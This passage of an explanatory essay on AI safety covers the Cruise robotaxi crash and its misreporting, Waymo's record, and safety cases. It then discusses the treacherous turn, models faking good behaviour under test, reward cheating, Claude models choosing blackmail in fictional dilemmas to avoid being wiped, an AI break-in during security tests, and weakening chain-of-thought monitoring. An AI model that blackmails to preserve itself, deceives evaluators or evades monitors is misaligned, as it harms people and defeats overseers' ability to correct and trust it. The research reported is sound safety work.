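The taxi's sensors had a clear view of the pedestrian crossing. While she was in its lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it reached her. The prediction was right, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other precautions when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

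The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. When the taxi finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in the road.

The sources disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent says in its summary that the taxi might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman cites a calculation from the body of the same report that braking when she landed in the lane would have prevented contact. A rough check suggests that only a very fast computer could have braked in time. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes hard (at 0.8 g) needs about 14 feet to stop, so the taxi had roughly a quarter of a second to react. Cruise's software took about half a second, and most people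 need up to 1.5 seconds even for an obvious hazard.

### Why the taxi moved again

The taxi's response to a collision depended on where the impact was. It was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, and to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision. To tell the two apart, the software used the person's last recorded position before impact. The taxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and registered a side collision.

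Even with this error, the taxi could have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. It moved because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software didn't recognise the spot as an acceptable place to stop. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. It stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A camera on the taxi's left side had her legs in view throughout.

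Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The weakness was in the design, which relied on the software knowing where a person was when its sensors were least able to locate her. Cruise had intended the manoeuvre to improve safety by moving a damaged car out of traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged this choice. He argues that after a collision a car should wait for a person to check before it moves, which seems clearly right, since a short delay does little harm. Exponent likewise concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

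In Shah and colleagues' terms, the dragging was a mistake, since the taxi deceived nobody and had no badly chosen goal. Ordinary engineering could probably have prevented it, as Shah and colleagues would expect, but Cruise's engineers had not anticipated the situation. In internal discussions, staff called it an "insane hypothetical".

### What Cruise told officials

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Senior managers were preoccupied with early news reports that had left out the Nissan. For most meetings, they planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, without mentioning the dragging themselves.

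| Audience | Date | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | October 3 | Nothing; their video ended before it |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | October 3 | The full video, with a discussion |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), meeting | October 3 | Nothing aloud; the video cut out before it |
| NHTSA, after the meeting | October 3 | The full video, followed by a written report that left it out |
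| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | October 3 | Nothing aloud; the two sides dispute whether the full video played |
| NHTSA, ten-day report | October | Nothing; the report said there were no updates |
| NHTSA, 30-day report | Early November | A description, added after GM urged it |

NHTSA's rules require a written account of what happens before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first two reports largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first. Two employees senior to him had approved that report's wording.

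Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's finding, even though companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

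The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. By then, Cruise had also added detail to its reports on four other crashes. Cruise was fined another $500,000 in the criminal case, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

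Prompt disclosure could have protected other people on the streets, though it would have come too late for the pedestrian, because the dragging was over within nine seconds. Cruise kept its other driverless taxis running in California for three more weeks, and the recall indicates that they could have made the same error. The chief executive had justified keeping them running by calling the crash an extremely rare event. California's incident reports for AI models similarly depend on developers' candour.

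### How many miles would show that a car is safe

The crash was the first in which a Cruise vehicle had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That record is weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers. By benchmarks that the robotaxi company Waymo later published, human drivers in the cities where it operates would injure a pedestrian about once every three million miles. A car that injured pedestrians at the same rate would have about a one-in-six chance of driving five million miles without injuring any.

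Deaths are much rarer, so test driving says even less about them. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of driving *m* miles without one is then e^(−*λm*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, a company must drive so far that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−*λm*) = 0.05, so *m* = ln 20 / *λ*.

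In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was below the US average. That average was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives *m* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

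The 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Even if a car's true death rate were 20% below the average, the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles would be 2.4, so the car would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without one.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Companies keep updating their software, and an update that fixes one kind of error can introduce another. Restarting the count after every small change would be too strict, because most of the software carries over. But if the company keeps counting the old miles, it needs some other reason to believe that the change did no harm, because those miles were driven before the update.

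The formula applies to other rare failures too. Critch's example of a million operations required a disaster rate of at most about six in ten million operations. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about five million disaster-free operations that resemble real use.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to the figure in the calculation, but Waymo's most severe crash category combines deaths with serious injuries. Serious injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing this category with human drivers takes far fewer miles than comparing deaths alone. The table shows Waymo's published crash rates, which count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

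| Outcome of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few crashes, because the top of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about nine, still some 85% below the human figure. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. The improvement was smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes that caused injuries.

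The comparison has several limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges:

- The human figures exclude freeways, and the cities get little snow.
- Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within a city but not for the time of day.
- It raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.
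- The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, as well as people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts point to the cars' reliance on roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of these factors seems large enough to explain the whole difference, and outsiders can check the results because Waymo publishes the underlying data. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a flaw shared by every car in a fleet, as Cruise's was, may cause no crashes until an unusual situation exposes it.

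### Recalls and investigations in 2026

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished updating their software in November 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for these violations since March.

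The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, is also looking into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Both agencies are investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

Freeway construction caused a similar problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways over such incidents, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then issued two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving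 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covered cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy for this problem and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. As in the Cruise crash, the software failed to deal with a person it had just detected. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

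The investigations are still open, but the repeated recalls suggest that fixing known cases may leave related ones unsolved, much as patches to KataGo did not cover new kinds of ring. They also show the value of an outside regulator. Waymo's average record was excellent throughout but did not reveal either problem.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers in several industries deal with the limits of testing by writing safety cases, like the ones that OpenAI requires for its research jobs. Each safety case covers a particular use of a system in particular conditions. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which establishes relevant facts; and an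 argument, which is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

An imaginary safety case for Cruise's taxi might include the following:

- **Claim:** after a collision, the taxi will not move while a person may be underneath it.
- **Argument:** the software detects frontal collisions with people and responds with an emergency stop.
- **Evidence:** the taxi stopped correctly in a large number of simulated frontal collisions.

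Writing the argument down makes its weak point easier to find. The argument depends on the software distinguishing a frontal collision from a side one, even when the car's body hides the person from the sensors. A reviewer could then ask for tests of that situation. Without an explicit argument, the developer might just run more of the tests the taxi already passes.

UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, applies this method to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman led the drafting. The standard calls for a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, and it lists many hazards and common errors that the case should address. Developers must justify their own criteria, since the standard doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. They must also have the case independently assessed and monitor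 vehicles on the road for signs that a claim is false.

A safety case can also use miles driven with older software. The developer can argue that an update affects only certain functions, test those thoroughly, and rely on the earlier record for the rest. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before each software release, using its safety framework and safety case. It says its crash statistics are a later check on that process and are not meant to show that the cars are safe enough.

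Waymo's recalls show that a safety case can miss important hazards. The people who write one usually want the system approved, so they have a reason to look for supporting evidence rather than faults. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only justifies a decision already made. Independent reviewers help, but only if they have enough access, and enough authority to reject the case.

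### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research priority that year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. In November 2026, after its pause in training, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had adopted them too. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

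The simplest argument that a frontier model is safe is that it cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence is that it fails tests of the relevant skills even when testers try hard to help it succeed. Once a model has those skills, this argument no longer works, and the developer may instead argue that monitoring and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it.

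In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue that AI developers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without many of the practices that made them useful. Their main complaint is that work on frontier AI has concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and gives little attention to earlier choices such as what to leave out of the training data. In aviation, engineers work on the safety case from the start of design until they retire the aircraft. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, as well as on test flights without crashes.

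They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published framework uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without reasoning to connect the two. Another proposal implies that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that a careful organisation matters more when the system is more capable. The Cruise case supports this view, because better reporting would have let regulators act sooner whatever the state of the software.

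Their own outline starts from the claim that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe. For two dangers, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, they call for evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also recommend a running log of hazards and a named person who decides whether to accept any remaining risk. They admit that many quantitative methods used in other industries may not work for AI.

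Lee and colleagues had explained two months earlier why the older methods fit AI poorly. Traditional safety cases assume a system with clear boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. A robotaxi company can specify the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits, because users can ask it to do almost anything and other companies can build it into their own products. Developers discover many of its abilities only after training. They may also update it without the knowledge of those who wrote a safety case for a product that uses it.

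This is a strong objection to any claim that a developer has listed every hazard, but it does much less to excuse neglecting the practices that Feakins and colleagues recommend. A company can record its design decisions and let outsiders challenge its reasoning without knowing every possible use. Lee and colleagues still propose templates for safety cases, which developers would update as they discover new abilities. This is close to the lifelong process that the York researchers want.

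The contrast with cars is also partly a matter of degree. City streets are nominally a defined setting, but they included a pedestrian thrown from another car and an officer who disappeared from view. AI developers can narrow the conditions a safety case has to cover. A case for a model that only a company's staff can use, with no internet access and constant monitoring, has to cover far fewer situations than one for a public release. OpenAI's separate reviews make this possible, as long as approval for one stage does not count as approval for the next.

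One reason tests are less reliable for frontier models than for cars is that a deceptive model might behave better when it is being tested. A fixed boundary on the model's use would not solve this problem. A safety case for a frontier model therefore needs, besides tests, evidence that would hold even if the model were faking good behavior, such as proof that its container blocks every outside connection.

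## Do lessons from today's systems carry over to advanced AI?

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether people can learn anything about AGI from failures like the Cruise crash. The answer can differ for findings, methods and institutions. A finding is a claim about how systems behave, for example that ranking posts by engagement favours angry ones. A method is a procedure people can apply to a new system, such as writing a safety case. Institutions include regulators, laws, standards and professional habits.

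A research method can carry over to new systems even when an earlier finding does not. Testing for hiring bias with paired applications works on both employers and language models, but Gao and colleagues did not find the earlier bias against Black applicants in the newer models they tested.

### The case for continuity

In a 2019 commentary, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it is a mistake to split the field between people who study current AI and people who worry about far more capable systems. In their view, many of the same problems, such as making systems reliable, arise at every level of capability. Norms and institutions also take years to build, so the ones people set up now will affect how society handles later systems.

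In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". People use them to distinguish current AI from advanced AI, immediate effects from distant ones, well-understood problems from speculative ones, and ordinary harms from extreme ones. An issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. A biased algorithm already in use, for example, might add to inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases, along with systems more capable than those of 2020 but well short of AGI.

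The labels also made people misunderstand each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk in advance. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison is less convincing now that serious forecasters give AI a substantial chance of outperforming top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

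*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had criticised safety research for a different kind of narrowness in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which compares real accidents with the problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot. They concluded that Amodei and colleagues' terms describe some of what goes wrong in deployment, but that explaining why safeguards fail or succeed also requires studying the people and organisations around a system.

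The Cruise crash supports them. Distributional shift is a fair description of software that misjudges the position of a person lying under a car, but none of the five problems covers Cruise's incomplete reports to regulators. Human failures like this are among the most likely to recur with advanced AI, because they come from how people work, not from what the AI can do. A recent example is the misconfigured test environments that let Anthropic's models reach the internet.

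### Why good behaviour now may not last

Bostrom foresaw how a record like Waymo's might mislead people. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines a period in which driverless vehicles and robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Developers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, and it behaves well, but only because it is still too weak to achieve its goals any other way. Once it is strong enough, it turns on people. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If a system might be planning one, its good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe, because a safe system would behave the same way.

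In a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicted that at some point, perhaps quite suddenly, an AI's abilities will start to carry over to a very wide range of new tasks, while its alignment will not. Many different tasks reward the same general skills, so getting better at some of them helps with the rest. Soares saw no similar force keeping a system's goals close to the intended ones. His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly pursue other things. If he is right, alignment methods that worked on weaker systems could all fail at about the same time, even if the AI had not been deceiving anyone for long.

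A method may also fail because people can no longer judge a system's work. Training on human ratings, for example, relies on raters noticing mistakes. If they can't notice them, training will reward work that only looks right, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

How serious these problems are depends partly on the pace of progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, expects developers to improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, argues that developers can learn from repeated failures. He doubts any one new model will gain a decisive advantage, since progress has been very smooth and new models need enormous investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky still fears that developers will run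 out of time.

Smooth progress makes a sudden turn less likely, but it doesn't guarantee enough time. The length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every three to five months, which leaves developers only a few generations of models to learn from before the systems become far more capable.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues from recent evidence about current systems that the risk of an AI takeover is exceptionally high. According to the host's summary of his lectures, current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the models did not come to treat people as obstacles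 and did not aim for complete control.

Failures in current systems are generally more informative than successes. Go programmers have known about KataGo's trouble with rings for years and still haven't eliminated it, so developers have little reason to expect weaknesses in larger, less understood systems to be easier to fix. A success is weaker evidence, because a stronger system may lack the property that made the method work. Some failures do disappear as systems improve, however. For example, better perception would probably have kept Cruise's taxi from losing track of the pedestrian.

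Bostrom's objection also applies only to evidence from the good behaviour of a system that might have a reason to fake it. KataGo's losses are still informative, and so is a test of whether a container blocks outside connections. His objection affects institutions least, because a regulator's power to demand records doesn't depend on whether the AI is honest. A sudden jump in abilities could still leave institutions no time to react.

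### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that discussing extinction is harmful. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes this line. The editors could have meant that such talk makes the public care less about present harms, or that it diverts money and political effort from them.

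Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 people from the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and Study 3 had 4,800 from the United States. Each treatment group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate dangers, or its benefits. A control group read none. The items were real news rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

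Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
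|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not used | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not used | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, and concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. All groups in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading a few alarming articles doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, but the experiments did not test years of such coverage.

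The experiments also can't show what happens to funding. Participants could rate both dangers higher at once, but funders have limited money and legislators have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results leave open questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention. It contrasts the results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

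*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked beyond public opinion and found little support for the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from current harms. Attention to current harms had not fallen, and in some cases it had grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, though attention to current harms might have grown even more without that discussion.

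Narrowing is clearest when institutions decide what to cover, as when the 2026 International AI Safety Report left out bias and privacy. This is a reasonable division of labour if the United Nations panel that was to assess broader concerns does so. Otherwise, bias and privacy will get less attention. Work on fairness and work on extinction risk can also support each other. Critch argues, for example, that rules on fairness make later rules on extinction easier to pass.

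### How little the two research communities interact

Lessons can carry over only if the people who work on advanced AI hear about them. Two studies of published papers suggest that AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little contact, although both studies have serious weaknesses.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", then had a language model discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers each.

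They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the groups lowers each group's rate but counts only once in the total. The three percentages imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the groups. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of field, only about half of collaborations would have stayed within a group.

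The separation is probably real, but its size depends on how Roytburg and Miller classified researchers. By their definitions, someone who writes only pure safety papers can't coauthor a paper with someone who writes only pure ethics papers, because the paper would have to be both. The links between the groups must therefore involve people who have worked in both fields, who make up 51% of the researchers in the network. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted these people's links. If they assigned each person to the field where that person had done more work, a link between two people who had worked in both could count as a link within one field.

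Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are also weaker than they first appear. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected through a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less connected, at 15.0%. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so it is weak evidence that contact between the groups is fragile. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether people read and use each other's work.

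Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 were safety papers from their earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it discusses the other field's positions or the dispute between the fields. It also scored integration, meaning how far the paper combines the two fields' ideas. They treated scores of 1 and 2 as low and left out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

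| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores behind their 95.4% figure measure only whether a paper discusses them. A paper about how a Go program counts liberties would count as disengaged, even though its subject gives no reason to mention AI ethics. Their simpler finding that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field is more informative.

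The scoring was also unreliable at first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are weak evidence of the model's accuracy because the human scores were no longer independent. The check also included only 100 papers from the disengaged category. If even 2% of the papers in that category were there by mistake, the model would have missed about 67, a lot compared with the 163 in the other three categories.

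The subjects of those 163 papers bear most directly on whether technical lessons carry over. The 59 papers that engaged with the other field mostly discussed values and governance. None of them addressed robustness to adversaries, while about a fifth of the papers that didn't engage did. Only six of the 163 papers dealt with interactions among multiple AI systems, which was one of Critch's main concerns. Both fields study what happens when data change after training, but ethics researchers usually ask whether a system stays fair, and safety researchers ask whether it still works. A joint study could test whether the same fix keeps a system both fair and working.

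### Whether alignment training generalises

Experiments on language models can test a narrower version of the question by checking whether training that improves a model's behaviour in one setting also improves it in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model has access to a company's emails and can avoid being wiped by blackmailing an employee about an affair.

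The Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think this was mainly because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats. That training was enough when people mostly used models for chatting, but it didn't prepare them to act on their own with software tools. If they're right, a change in how people used the models was enough to make the earlier training inadequate, even without a hidden goal.

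Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
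| A larger set of these explained examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| A person faces a dilemma and the AI gives good advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the advice examples were quite unlike the test. In them, someone else faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This training also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

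Training on dilemmas like those in the test carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Wu's patches to KataGo were similarly narrow.

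Other training that looked nothing like the test also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. This may not hold for other methods. In a separate project, AI agents developed alignment training, and Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks.

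These results show that some alignment training generalises well beyond its examples, which is evidence against the view that it only produces narrow habits. Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence on whether such training will keep working as models become more capable, and they did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward.

Later events also showed that a good test score doesn't rule out unsafe behavior. Anthropic had used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 carried out one of the four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. The fictional dilemmas had tested whether a model would do something plainly wrong to reach its goal, but Opus 4.7 had assumed that its target was a legitimate part of the exercise.

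In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful general assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that many kinds of training generalise poorly. Their experiments are better evidence that broad generalisation is possible, but Lindsey's assessment is a better guide to how often developers achieve it.

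Lindsey also describes how a common safety method, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, is becoming less reliable as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This can happen without a model hiding anything, since it may simply need fewer written steps. Lindsey's team has shifted towards inspecting models' internal activity directly and investigating real incidents. Developers will have to validate those methods again on each new model, because written reasoning also looked dependable until models needed less of it.
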